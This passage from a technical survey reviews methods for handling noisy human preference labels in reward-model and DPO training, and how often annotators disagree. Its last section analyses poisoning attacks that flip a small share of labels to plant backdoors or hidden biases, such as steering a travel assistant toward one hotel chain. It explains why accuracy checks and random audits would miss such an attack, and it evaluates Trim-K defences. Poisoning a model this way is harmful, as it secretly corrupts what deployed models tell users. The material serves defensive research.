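| Conservative DPO | 53.9 | 67.1 | 60.9 | 49.1 |
| Robust DPO | 47.7 | 57.8 | 56.8 | 54.1 |
| ROPO | 54.1 | 67.3 | 62.0 | 49.2 |
| FA-DPO | 70.8 | 69.8 | 98.8 | 78.6 |

FA-DPO's very large lead in accuracy also held for two bigger models on UltraFeedback at the same flip rate. It reached 78.9% with Llama-3.1-8B and 78.5% with Mistral-7B, while the other methods reached at most 66.6% and 64.4%. The win rates on UltraFeedback are much closer. DPO's implicit reward was barely better than chance there, yet its replies still beat the starting model's 64% of the time.

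The way the researchers created the flips explains much of the lead. They used a logistic model of the same form as the one FA-DPO fits, reversed every label to which it gave a flip probability of at least 80%, and left the rest unchanged. A pair's features therefore completely determined whether its label flipped. As with the tax pair, methods with a single flip rate could get the flipped pairs right only by generalising from the others.

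The accuracy of ordinary DPO fits this explanation. On HH_Golden, it was 93.5%, 83.5%, 73.3% and 58.6% at flip rates of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, close to the share of labels that the researchers had not flipped. DPO seems to have learned the flips as if they were preferences. Robust DPO did worse than DPO on both datasets at 40%, as one would expect from a correction that amplifies whatever most labels favour.

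The researchers made the test somewhat harder by giving FA-DPO only the length features when they added flips. But length was one of the properties behind the flips, and on HH_Golden the better reply is so easy to recognise that a reversed label stands out. The experiments are good evidence that FA-DPO can find flips that follow a simple rule in features it is given, but they don't test whether people's mistakes follow such a rule.

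### RIME

Another approach is to look for suspect labels without modelling where they come from. *RIME* does this for simulated robots by adding a filter to PEBBLE. The filter uses each label's logistic loss under the current reward model:

- If the loss is below a threshold, RIME keeps the label.
- If the loss is above 6.9, meaning that the model gives the recorded label a probability below 0.1%, RIME reverses the label.
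- Anything in between stays out of training for that round.

The threshold depends on the largest loss among the labels RIME trusted in the previous round. It also rises when the losses vary widely, because a robot keeps discovering new behaviour and the reward model is often wrong about it at first. Before any labels arrive, RIME trains the reward model to predict a bonus for exploring new states, so the filter doesn't start from random scores.

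With 30% uniform flips, a walking robot trained with RIME reached an average return of 741, compared with 431 for PEBBLE and 425 for PEBBLE with label smoothing at s = 0.05. In a small test, five students who knew nothing about robotics labelled clips of a one-legged robot learning to do backflips. Nearly 40% of their labels disagreed with an expert's reward formula, but 100 labels were enough to train the robot to do consecutive backflips with RIME, which clearly outperformed PEBBLE.

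A filter based on the loss works best when the wrong labels are on clear-cut pairs. If the reward model scores the better clip higher by a margin of 5, a wrong label has a loss of 5.0 and a right one has a loss of 0.007. At a margin of 0.2, the losses are 0.80 and 0.60, so no threshold separates them reliably.

### RIME when flips depend on the clips

Li and colleagues tested RIME on flips that depend on the clips, at overall rates of 10% to 40%. The main tasks were a two-legged walker, a running cheetah and a four-legged robot. The researchers chose the flipped pairs in several ways:

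- Similarity noise targets the pairs whose two clips are closest together. The researchers measured distance either directly or in a compressed representation learned by a neural network.
- Magnitude noise targets the pairs whose clips differ most in the force applied at the joints.
- Margin noise targets the pairs that the current reward model scores most nearly equal.
- Hybrid noise combines margin noise with one of the other kinds.

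Counting the two distance measures and their hybrids separately gives seven kinds of noise and 84 combinations of noise, task and rate. In 58 of these, RIME's final return was lower than with uniform flips at the same rate. For the cheetah at a rate of 40%, the return was 309 with uniform flips and 270 with direct similarity noise, but only 2 with margin noise and almost zero with a hybrid of the two. As with the near-identical pictures of the pole, wrong labels on similar clips did limited damage. Flips on pairs that the reward model could not yet rank were far worse for the cheetah, because the model has most to learn from the labels on those pairs. The walker's return was often higher with margin noise than with uniform flips, so the effect depends on the task.

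Li and colleagues also compared RIME with PEBBLE, SURF and RUNE, a variant of PEBBLE that explores more where the reward is uncertain. None of these three methods is designed to remove wrong labels. Li and colleagues report that RIME was not consistently the best method in 94% of cases for the cheetah, 63% for the walker and 56% for the four-legged robot. RIME does better in the tables of final returns. With flips that depend on the clips, at least one of the other methods beat it in 24 of 28 combinations for the cheetah, 13 of 28 for the walker and 8 of 28 for the four-legged robot, a total of 45 out of 84.

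Even that comparison puts RIME at a disadvantage, because it picks the best of three rivals after the fact. Against PEBBLE alone, RIME had the higher return in 54 of the 84 combinations, though in only 10 of 28 for the cheetah. The filter therefore helps more often than not, but far less dependably than the results with uniform flips suggest. Each figure is an average over five runs that often differed widely, so many of these comparisons could have gone the other way. For the hybrid of margin and magnitude noise, the researchers also tried several mixtures and chose one for each task and rate, so that noise may look harder than it usually is.

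Knowing the source of the errors helped considerably. For the walker with similarity noise, Li and colleagues removed the most similar pairs in proportion to the true flip rate, which consistently beat RIME alone. At flip rates of 30% and 40%, keeping only the least similar half of the pairs also helped. A developer using human annotators would seldom know the exact flip rate, but might well know that the annotators' mistakes fall mainly on near-identical replies.

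### SelectiveRM

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, assume that similar texts deserve similar scores. Their method, SelectiveRM, judges single replies labelled good or bad, so a developer would have to adapt it for comparisons. It relies on optimal transport, a mathematical technique for finding the cheapest way to match one collection of items to another. Each training step works as follows:

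1. A frozen language model turns each prompt and reply into a vector of numbers.
2. For every label and every prediction in the batch, the algorithm computes a cost. This is the squared distance between the two texts plus the loss of that prediction on that label.
3. It finds the cheapest way to match a fraction κ of the labels to predictions, and leaves the rest unmatched.
4. It trains the reward model on the matched labels only.

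Suppose a batch contains ten nearly identical replies, nine labelled good and one labelled bad, and the model has learned to predict "good" for all of them. Matching the bad label to any of these predictions gives a high loss, and matching it to a prediction for a different kind of text gives a large distance. With κ = 0.9, the plan with the lowest combined loss and distance leaves that label out.

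Pan and colleagues converted ratings from three datasets into good and bad labels and flipped 20% of each. The table shows the mean squared error on clean test data for each method, including two simplified versions of theirs.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.083 | 0.120 | 0.089 |
| Forward correction | 0.080 | 0.117 | 0.083 |
| SelectiveRM, all labels matched | 0.067 | 0.116 | 0.072 |
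| SelectiveRM, no text distance | 0.065 | 0.109 | 0.062 |
| SelectiveRM | 0.063 | 0.107 | 0.057 |

SelectiveRM also had a lower error than 14 other methods for noisy labels, though the best of these had errors nearly as low, at 0.066, 0.108 and 0.062. Qwen2.5-7B gave safe answers to 74.5% of the harmful requests in HarmBench when trained on SelectiveRM's scores, compared with 72.7% after ordinary reward training.

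We can learn little from these results about flips that depend on content, because the paper describes the flips only by their rate in each class. The version without text distance did almost as well as the full method, which is also puzzling, because it can match a label to the prediction for a completely unrelated text. That should make the label nearly useless for learning which replies are good. The comparison with similar texts may therefore not be the main reason that SelectiveRM works.

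Pan and colleagues prove a bound on the error against the true labels, but only for the examples that the method keeps. A method that discarded every hard example could have a very low error bound and still score hard replies inaccurately. The proof also assumes that the true score changes gradually between similar texts. This may not hold for arithmetic problems, where two solutions can differ in a single digit although only one is right.

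Consistent mistakes are also a problem for SelectiveRM. If annotators regularly approve long, wrong answers to tax questions, the one careful annotator who marks such an answer as bad looks like the outlier.

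## What happens with unaltered human data

A developer who starts from real comparisons doesn't know which labels are flipped. The most direct clue to how many are wrong is how often two people agree about the same pair, or how often one person gives the same answer when shown a pair again.

### How often annotators agree

*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang et al.) cites an average agreement of about 63% between Anthropic's researchers and its crowd workers for HH-RLHF, compared with 73% among InstructGPT's labellers. Two people choosing at random would agree half the time, so 63% is about a quarter of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

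Either labelling errors or real differences in preference could explain this figure, as with InstructGPT's 73%. If everyone has the same true preference and each label is wrong with probability ε, two labels agree with probability 1 − 2ε(1 − ε), which is 63% when ε is about 25%. If the researchers still shared that preference with the crowd workers but never made mistakes, the crowd workers' error rate would be 37%. If nobody made mistakes, 63% agreement would mean that people split about three to one on each pair.

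Agreement also depends on which replies are paired. People who compared replies from Wang and colleagues' finished chatbots agreed with one another 93% of the time, possibly because the paired replies differed more from each other than those in HH-RLHF.

Asking annotators to judge the same pair twice would help separate slips from real differences in taste. Someone who likes short answers will choose the short one both times, while a careless click seldom repeats. If slips were the only source of variation and happened 5% of the time, annotators would agree with themselves on 90.5% of pairs. However, people may remember their first answer, and the test can't distinguish a lazy habit of picking the longer reply from a stable taste. *PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang et al., 2026) names inconsistency within annotators as a problem in crowdsourced comparisons of robot behaviour but gives no rate for it.

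### Where the 20–40% figure comes from

Zhang and colleagues, in *Two Minds Better Than One*, write that 20–40% of the pairs in public preference datasets may be corrupted. One of their sources is Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, who call the pairs "noisy", meaning that the label disagrees with a reference judgement such as an expert's. They collected their figures from earlier work:

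| Who gave the preference | Data | Share counted as noisy |
|---|---|---|
| People | MT-Bench | 19–37% |
| AI judges | Five datasets | 15–41% |
| Reward models | Four datasets | 21–37% |

Only the first row is about human labels, and they come from MT-Bench, a small set of test questions for chatbots rather than a training set. The row gives a range because ties can be treated in two ways. Two human judges disagreed on 19% of pairs when both named a winner, and on 37% when a tie counted as a third possible answer. These figures measure how often people disagreed and don't show who was right.

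The other rows measure how often an AI system's choices differed from human labels. For example, the 26% for comparisons based on Reddit votes is a reward model's error rate, which is little evidence of how many votes were mistaken.

Zhang and colleagues also put the noise in HH-RLHF at 20–30%, citing *Secrets of RLHF Part II*. That estimate comes from reward models that disagreed with their own training labels. Neither figure comes from experts relabelling a random sample of the training data.

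Gao and colleagues trained a small language model with DPO on simulated preferences. While the noise rate was below 30%, raising it by ten percentage points lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. *When Human Preferences Flip* quotes only the steepest drop, which makes moderate noise sound more harmful than it was.

### Why annotators disagree

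Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied two datasets in which several annotators compared each pair of replies. MultiPref has four annotators for each of 10,000 pairs, and HelpSteer2 has three to five for each of 12,000. Annotators favoured different replies on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, leaving out pairs where nobody had more than a slight preference. On 11% of all pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2, at least one annotator strongly preferred one reply and at least one strongly preferred the other.

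Each extra vote adds another chance of error, so these shares are not flip rates. If everyone had the same true preference and ties never occurred, a 12% flip rate would split four annotators on about 39% of pairs.

The researchers read samples of the divided pairs and recorded the likely causes of each split. A pair could have more than one cause.

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
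| Length of the reply | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in a reply | 14% | 24% |

The last row covers mistakes by the chatbot, such as a false statement that some annotators missed or minded less, but not careless clicks by annotators. Multiplying the row's figures by the share of divided pairs gives 5% to 6% of all pairs in each dataset. On those pairs, a careful reader could perhaps show that one of the votes was mistaken.

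This method cannot detect carelessness. The researchers looked for features of the replies that could explain each disagreement, so if a random click caused a disagreement over two replies of very different length, they would attribute it to length. Their own classifications also matched only moderately, with a kappa of about 0.6, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Still, most disagreements between annotators have a sensible explanation, so careless errors are unlikely to cause most of them. The listed causes are mostly matters of taste. Annotators also disagree about whether and how a chatbot should refuse a request, and those disagreements more plausibly reflect different values.

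### Ten reward models judge their own training data

*Secrets of RLHF Part II* was an early attempt to find the bad labels in a real dataset. Wang and colleagues scored the study, running and address pairs with ten reward models, each started from Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters and trained on the comparisons in a different random order. They called the models' average margin the preference strength. It was negative for about a quarter of the training pairs, which means that on average the models scored the recorded loser higher even after training on the label.

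The researchers then sorted the pairs by strength, split them into ten equal groups and trained a new reward model on each. Models trained on the weakest two groups did worse than chance on the validation set, and models trained on the next two scored about 50%. Models trained on the remaining groups did much better, though the one trained on the strongest group was not the best. Its training loss quickly fell to zero while its validation loss rose, which the researchers attribute to the model learning surface patterns.

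They tried three remedies. One reverses suspect labels and another smooths them. The third, an adaptive margin, changes the loss to −log σ(m − μ), where μ is the pair's preference strength. (The printed formula has μ outside the logarithm, where it would have no effect on training.) The remedies worked differently on each part of the data:

| Part of the data | Reversing labels | Smoothing | Adaptive margin |
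|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest 10% | Clear gain | Reduced the harm | Helped after reversal, most of all with smoothing |
| Pairs near zero | Not tested | Almost no effect | Slight gain |
| Strongest 10% | Not tested | Clear gain | Small gain alone, large gain with smoothing |

Label smoothing helped most by keeping the model from becoming overconfident about easy pairs. It did little for near-ties, whose margins were already small.

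When a preference is strong, the adaptive margin makes the loss push for a larger margin. In the pair about a singer's address, where μ is 9.16, the loss keeps pushing hard until the margin is above 9. A negative μ should also weaken the effect of a suspect label. In the study pair, where μ is −5.86, a wrong label would push a margin of −3 with strength 0.054 instead of 0.953. Even so, the model trained with only the adaptive margin overfitted to noisy labels much as the ordinary model did.

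Wang and colleagues next trained policies with PPO, without a KL penalty. The policy's KL divergence from its starting point rose sharply and erratically late in training with the ordinary reward model and the one that used only the adaptive margin, but it rose steadily with reward models whose training had included reversed or smoothed labels. GPT-4 judged that all the modified reward models led to much safer answers to harmful prompts, with smaller gains on ordinary requests. Each comparison used only 100 prompts.

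This is good evidence that the method finds labels that contradict the rest of the dataset, but weaker evidence that those labels are wrong. Annotators who honestly preferred shorter answers could also get negative strengths. A model trained only on their votes would do worse than chance on everyone else's, and reversing their votes would raise its accuracy.

GPT-4 provides a partial check. It rejected 84% of the labels in the weakest group of validation pairs and 46% of those near zero. If its rejection rates for the negative quarter of the training data lay between these two, the rejected labels there would make up about 12% to 21% of the whole dataset. This estimate is better supported than 25%, but it still measures disagreement with GPT-4.

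### Gains without added flips

Chowdhury and colleagues did not flip any labels when they tested robust DPO on Anthropic's comparisons. They assumed a flip rate of 10% and measured how much each method improved the starting model's win rate against the replies that annotators chose. With Llama-2-7b, the improvement was 51.2% for robust DPO, 45.8% for DPO and 39.2% for conservative DPO. The order was the same with GPT-2 Large, at 24.3%, 22.2% and 18.3%, and in their film-review experiment, where they flipped 40% of the labels. But the paper gives no error bars for the dialogue results, so the two-point lead with GPT-2 Large could easily be chance.

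*Two Minds Better Than One* runs the same reward-model tests with and without added flips, which allows a closer comparison. Zhang and colleagues' method, collaborative reward modelling (CRM), trains two reward models side by side. In each batch, each model picks the pairs with the smallest loss, and the other model trains on them. Without added flips, each model picks 80% of the batch. The exchange makes it harder for a model to reinforce its own mistakes. The table shows the change in RewardBench accuracy relative to ordinary training, in percentage points.

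| Training data and method | No added flips | 20% added | 40% added |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, label smoothing | +3.2 | +3.5 | −7.2 |
| HH-RLHF, backward correction | +7.5 | +3.4 | −1.6 |
| HH-RLHF, CRM | +11.1 | +10.4 | +9.9 |
| Skywork, label smoothing | −2.3 | +5.4 | +1.1 |
| Skywork, backward correction | −2.5 | +4.3 | −2.7 |
| Skywork, CRM | +2.3 | +9.4 | +8.8 |

Smoothing and correction helped on unaltered HH-RLHF but hurt on unaltered Skywork, a carefully curated dataset. Both methods helped on Skywork after the researchers flipped 20% of its labels. HH-RLHF therefore behaves like a dataset that already contains a fair amount of noise.

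Removing the flattening cannot be the whole explanation, though. Smoothing shrinks the margins and correction stretches them, yet without added flips both raised accuracy with HH-RLHF and lowered it with Skywork. Both change how the network fits difficult pairs, which may affect accuracy more than margin size does.

Dropping pairs also helped the policies. Zhang and colleagues trained one reward model on the half of the data with low, stable losses and another on the full dataset. On harmless dialogue, the policy trained with the first model won 64.3% of its comparisons, while the policy trained with the second won 40.3%. On helpful dialogue, the win rates were 40.7% and 32.0%.

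R³M, which caps the influence of each label, also helped on unaltered data. Bukharin and colleagues used Claude 3 Sonnet to compare the trained models' replies with the reference model's on 800 prompts. Adding R³M to DPO raised the win rate from 59.9% to 64.1% on dialogue and from 57.7% to 62.1% on summaries. On summaries, the share of losses also rose, from about 9% to 11%, because there were fewer ties, so the net gain was closer to two points than four.

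R³M gave a nonzero outlier term to 1.2% of the dialogue pairs and 10.8% of the summary pairs, which the researchers take as a sign that the summary data may be noisier. These shares depend on the penalty λ that the researchers chose, so they aren't estimates of the error rate and can't be compared directly with the 20–40% claim. Still, Claude agreed with the recorded label less often on the flagged pairs, so the method picked out doubtful ones.

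Results on real and artificial noise differ most for FA-DPO, which estimates a flip rate for each pair. With 40% injected flips, its accuracy was 18.9 points above DPO's on UltraFeedback and 40.2 points above on HH_Golden. Without injected flips, the leads were 4.8 and 0.7 points. On unaltered UltraFeedback, FA-DPO's win rate was 66.9%, against 67.0% for DPO. These datasets are a poor test of human error, because UltraFeedback's labels came from AI feedback and HH_Golden's preferred and rejected replies differ so much that DPO ranked 98.9% of the pairs correctly.

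Tests with injected label flips therefore overstate how much most of these methods will help a developer. The large RewardBench gains from training on HH-RLHF are an exception, and on curated data the same methods can make results worse.

### A test set with the same mistakes

Developers usually set aside part of the dataset for testing. If the annotators' mistakes follow a pattern, the test labels contain that pattern too, so a model that learns it scores higher.

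Suppose 80% of the test pairs are straightforward, with 5% of their labels wrong. The other 20% resemble the tax question, where 60% of annotators choose the long, wrong answer. A reward model that ranks every pair correctly matches 95% of the labels on the straightforward pairs but only 40% on the rest, or 84% overall. A second model, which has learned to favour length on the tax-like pairs, matches 60% of their labels, or 88% overall. A developer would choose the second model, although it ranks a fifth of the pairs incorrectly.

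In Wang and colleagues' experiments on HH-RLHF, the ordinary reward model and the one with only an adaptive margin scored highest on the original validation set. The accuracy of both fluctuated on a set that GPT-4 had relabelled and on the pairs where GPT-4 agreed with the original label, while the models trained on reversed or smoothed labels were steadier and better overall. The differences between methods came mainly from the ambiguous and probably mislabelled pairs.

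*Two Minds Better Than One* shows the same pattern. With unaltered HH-RLHF, backward correction raised accuracy by 1.2 points on test pairs from the same dataset but by 7.5 points on RewardBench, so a developer who tested only on HH-RLHF would have seen little reason to use the method.

Collecting more votes per pair reduces random errors but makes a shared bias look more certain. If each annotator independently errs 20% of the time, a majority of five is wrong on 6% of pairs. On the tax-like pairs, where 60% of annotators make the same mistake, a majority of five is wrong 68% of the time.

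Experts with time to check the answers are less likely to share that bias. But where the facts don't settle the matter, their tastes may differ from those of the chatbot's users. A sound test would therefore have several careful experts judge the factual pairs and many ordinary users vote on matters of taste.

AI judges are a cheaper substitute with biases of their own. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues found that an AI judge picked a winner about as often on MultiPref pairs where annotators disagreed (73.8%) as on pairs where they agreed (73.1%). When annotators disagreed about whether the chatbot should refuse, the judge chose the compliant reply in 68% of cases and the refusal in 18%. A method that makes a chatbot more compliant could therefore win such a test without handling wrong labels any better.

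Zhang and colleagues recommend keeping only high-agreement pairs in general benchmarks. This prevents a judge from penalizing a reasonable minority answer, but developers can then no longer use the benchmark to check whether a reward model is overconfident where annotators disagree. For that, they would need to keep the divided pairs as a separate test and compare the model's probabilities with the share of annotators who chose each answer.

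### What to do with a divided vote

Suppose three of four annotators prefer A. The label could be the majority choice, or each vote could count as a separate training example. The table shows the resulting targets and best margins for this pair alone.

| Training label | Target for A | Best margin |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 100% | None finite |
| Majority vote, smoothed with s = 0.05 | 95% | 2.94 |
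| Separate votes | 75% | 1.10 |
| Separate votes, smoothed with s = 0.05 | 72.5% | 0.97 |
| Separate votes, corrected for 10% flips | 81% | 1.47 |
| Separate votes, corrected for 25% flips | 100% | None finite |

Smoothing the majority vote gives a three-to-one pair the same target as a unanimous one. It lowers the model's confidence by an amount unrelated to the dissenting vote, so the minority view is still lost from the data. Loss correction can also erase that view by treating sincere disagreement as flipped labels. Removing the dissenting vote is right if the annotator made a mistake, but if they simply prefer shorter answers, keeping the votes separate gives the accurate label, and smoothing them slightly exaggerates the disagreement.

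*Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2024) gives a condition for graded labels to work, called marginal unbiasedness or the wisdom of the crowd. The labels for a pair must on average equal the true preference probability. Vote shares from a random group of careful annotators meet this condition, even though any one share may be far off. If 75% of people prefer A, four annotators split exactly three to one for A only 42% of the time. Smoothed labels fail the condition unless the preference is evenly split. In the paper's experiments, labels with more levels led to more accurate reward models on both familiar and new kinds of data.

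Training on every vote does not guarantee that the model learns where people disagree. Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley–Terry reward models on MultiPref with majority labels and with all votes. On pairs where annotators agreed, the average predicted probability for the preferred reply was 79% with majority labels and 67% with all votes. Yet given one divided pair and one agreed pair, the model trained on all votes would still identify the divided one by its margin less than half the time. The extra votes had reduced the margins in general, not just on divided pairs.

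A model that predicts both an average reward and a variance for each reply did better, because it can give a reply a high average score and still mark it as divisive. On MultiPref, it ranked a divided pair as more divisive than an agreed one 61.5% of the time, and it predicted which reply people preferred as accurately as the ordinary model. A single margin can't separate indifference from division, because it is zero both when nobody cares which of two replies they get and when two equal camps feel strongly in opposite directions.

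Even if the reward model's probabilities are accurate, the policy may rarely or never give the minority the reply they prefer. With a margin of 1.10, the best KL-penalised policy multiplies the odds of A over B by 3^(1/β). This factor is 3 when β = 1, 9 when β = 0.5 and about 59,000 when β = 0.1. Best-of-n selection always returns A if both replies are among the samples and nothing scores higher. To serve the minority, a developer has to act on the disagreement when training or running the policy, for example by having the chatbot ask how much detail the user wants.

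### Several reward functions

Another option is to fit several reward functions instead of one for everyone. Yuan and colleagues developed PrefMoE for simulated robots, using unaltered labels from 100 crowd workers for the walking and running tasks. It contains four reward networks, called experts. For each clip, another network sets the weights for averaging the experts' scores. An added penalty keeps one expert from receiving most of the weight.

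On six walking and running tasks, where an expert policy scores 100, robots trained with PrefMoE averaged 84.3. The same model with a single expert averaged 77.4, and a two-expert version gained 4.2 of the 6.9 points between them. The advantage over a single expert was negligible with labels from ten annotators and grew as the pool expanded to 100, with the number of comparisons held constant. On object-handling tasks, which had ten annotators, four experts averaged 74.6% success and one expert averaged 73.4%.

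Yuan and colleagues also added random flips to the walking and running data. Each additional 10% of flipped labels lowered PrefMoE's score by about 3.4 points and the single-expert model's by 6.8. With 30% added, PrefMoE kept 88% of its original score and the single-expert model 74%. PrefMoE's advantage on unaltered labels was substantial, unlike the gain in the FA-DPO experiments, and it grew as flips were added.

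The results do not show that each expert represents a group of people. The weights depend on the clip, and the model has no information about who supplied each label. Every clip gets a single score, so PrefMoE can't predict that one annotator will prefer the faster of two gaits and another the steadier one, though it can learn that speed matters more in some clips and stability in others. Some of the improvement may come from having more parameters, since the single-expert version is a smaller network. A larger pool of annotators also brings in more careless ones as well as more points of view. To keep annotators' preferences separate, a reward model would need some information about who was judging, which most public comparison datasets leave out.

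## When someone chooses which labels to flip

An attacker picks errors that add up, while the errors of annotators who slip or get bored partly cancel out because they have no common aim. In the usual threat model, the attacker can read the whole dataset and reverse up to K labels, but can't add comparisons or rewrite replies. The developer sees only the finished dataset. The attacker could be the contractor from earlier who wants a travel assistant to recommend a certain hotel chain, or whoever runs the software that trains the reward model.

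### How many flips an attack needs

In the lowest published figures, attackers needed to corrupt less than 1% of the comparisons. *SAFER* (2025), a paper on safety in reward models, cites an attack on DPO that needed 0.5% poisoned comparisons to plant a backdoor, a harmful behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a chosen trigger. It also cites *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning* (2024), where flipping 0.3% of the labels was enough to manipulate a model. The attack in *Best-of-Venom* (2024) added new comparisons instead of flipping old ones, and these made up about 5% of a public dataset. For *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) tested how vulnerable 22 widely used language models are to poisoned comparisons in eight scenarios. They warn that a poisoned model can produce hidden biases or malicious content while otherwise seeming to work normally.

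Theoretical work suggests larger numbers, mainly because it assumes the attacker wants to dictate the entire policy. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) analyses how many comparisons such an attacker must add. According to *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026), that number grows in proportion to the size of the original dataset. The same paper proves that an attacker who flips labels instead needs at least as many flips as the length of the clean training gradient at the target policy, divided by 2β. That gradient is a sum over all comparisons, so for a fixed target the minimum also grows with the dataset. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) studies the fewest flips needed to lead a reward model to a chosen target. A narrow goal, such as changing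 the answers on one subject, can need far fewer flips.

In *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms*, Entezami and Naseh (2025) simulated a dishonest training platform. A classifier marked 25% of 6,192 comparisons from HH-RLHF as containing hate speech, and the platform flipped labels only among those pairs. Flipping a quarter of the marked pairs, about 6% of the dataset, lowered one small reward model's accuracy from 65.7% to 63.7% and another's from 66.7% to 65.6%. A developer who looked only at accuracy would hardly notice, but the chatbots trained on the poisoned reward models wrote text that a clean reward model scored differently, usually lower.

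The evidence for that shift is a set of plots of reward distributions. Every model had fewer than a billion parameters. The second reward model was slightly more accurate when half of the marked pairs were flipped than when a quarter were, so accuracy differences of this size are partly chance.

### What a single flip does

Suppose the policy is log-linear, so training adjusts only the last layer. Let v be the recorded winner's features minus the recorded loser's, where a reply's features are the numbers that enter that layer. Yang and colleagues prove that reversing the label shifts the gradient of the DPO loss by exactly βv, whatever the policy has learned so far.

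A correct label and a reversed one push the margin in opposite directions, with strengths that always add up to 1. At a margin of 3, for example, the strengths are 0.047 for the correct label and 0.953 for the reversed one. Flipping a label therefore changes the push by 1 at any margin.

Label smoothing, which subtracts s from every push, only reduces the effect of a flip from 1 to 1 − 2s, or 0.9 at s = 0.05. Robust DPO increases the effect to 1/(1 − 2ε), or 2.5 at a flip rate ε of 30%. The larger effect is harmless on average if the flips are random, but an attacker can choose pairs whose shifts all point the same way, and the correction then amplifies the attack.

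### Two per cent overall, 80% on one subject

Suppose a travel company has 100,000 comparisons. In 2,500 of them, one reply recommends a particular hotel chain and the other recommends a better hotel. Every honest annotator prefers the second reply. A contractor reverses 2,000 of these labels. The overall flip rate is only 2%, but among these 2,500 it is 80%, so their labels favour the chain four to one.

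The table gives the margin by which a flexible model then prefers the chain, assuming that people agree about all the other pairs and that the model can learn about hotels separately.

| Method | Margin in favour of the chain |
|---|---|
| Logistic loss | 1.39 |
| Label smoothing, s = 0.05 | 1.21 |
| Mixup in the last layer | about 1.7 |
| Correction for 2% flips | 1.47 |
| Correction for 20% flips | no finite margin |
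| Sigmoid loss (symmetric) | no finite margin |

Every method gets the preference backwards. Smoothing slightly reduces the model's confidence in it. Mixup combines most hotel pairs with correctly labelled pairs on other subjects, but those contain no information about hotels, so they don't dilute the false preference. Correcting for a 2% flip rate, which is the true average, makes the error slightly worse. The guarantee for symmetric losses requires a flip rate below one half within each pair, and here it is 80%. R³M, which caps the influence of each label, raises the margin to about 2.5 with its cap at 0.3, because the cap mostly weakens the 500 correct labels that now contradict the model.

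The usual checks would probably miss the attack. If experts relabel 500 random comparisons, they will find about ten errors and correctly estimate a flip rate of 2%. They will detect the attack only if they notice that all ten errors favour the same chain. A test set taken from the same data contains the same flips, so a model that has learned to prefer the chain matches 99.5% of the test labels, while a correct model matches only 98%.

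A less flexible model might still recommend the better hotel if it has learned what makes a hotel good from thousands of other comparisons. But no one can detect the attack from the hotel labels alone, because they look the same as an honest four-to-one preference for the chain. A defence therefore needs other information, such as a limit on the number of flips or a record of who supplied each label.

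### Trim-K: removing the pairs with the most leverage

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, turn the constant gradient shift into a defence. The length of βv measures how much a flip on that pair could move the gradient. It is the same whichever reply the label favours, so a developer can compute it even after an attack. Trim-K robust DPO works in three steps:

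1. Compute this impact score for every pair.
2. Remove the K pairs with the highest scores, where K is the largest number of flips the developer wants to guard against.
3. Train on the rest with ordinary DPO.

Soft-Trim-K keeps all the pairs but gives less weight to the K pairs with the highest scores. In the main experiment, the weight rose from 9% for the highest-scoring pair to almost 100% for the pair at rank K.

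Yang and colleagues prove that, whichever K labels the attacker reverses, the gradient under Trim-K differs from that of DPO on clean data by at most

C + Kδ/(N − K)

Here N is the number of comparisons, δ is the highest score among the remaining pairs, and C is the bias caused by discarding clean data. If training stays within a bounded region, this also limits how far the policy can drift, however long training lasts.

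The guarantee is weaker than it looks because C depends on the clean labels, which the developer doesn't have. The developer must instead use an upper bound on C, which includes the sum of the K highest scores divided by N. That term is the most that K flips could shift the gradient of ordinary DPO. The developer therefore can't compute a tighter limit on the gradient for trimming than for DPO with no defence, so the case for trimming has to rest on experiments.

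The main experiment trained a single layer on fixed text features, using 160,000 comparisons from SHP, the Reddit dataset. The attacker flipped 30% of the labels. The table shows how far each policy ended up from the policy DPO learns on clean data, measured as KL divergence over 100 candidate replies per prompt. Lower is better. "Highest impact" means the attacker flipped the pairs with the highest scores, and "targeted" means the attacker chose flips to steer the policy towards a specific target.

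| Method | No flips | Random | Highest impact | Targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Robust DPO, given the true rate | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| Trim-K | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Soft-Trim-K | 0 | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| DPO with a penalty | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K with a penalty | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |

Robust DPO is the best method against random flips and by far the worst against targeted ones, which is expected because its correction multiplies the effect of each flip by 2.5.

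Trim-K did best against an attack in which the attacker and the defender ranked the pairs by the same score, so trimming removed every flipped label. In the targeted attack, trimming removed only 42% of the flipped labels, along with 27,768 clean pairs. The flip rate among the remaining pairs fell from 30% to 25%, but the policy ended up further from the clean policy than it did with ordinary DPO.

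The penalty in the last two rows discourages the policy from moving away from its starting point. It accounts for most of the improvement against the targeted attack, and trimming adds only a little. But the penalty also makes the policy learn less from every label, flipped or not. Even with no flipped labels, a policy trained with the penalty ends up further from the clean policy than one trained without it on randomly flipped labels.

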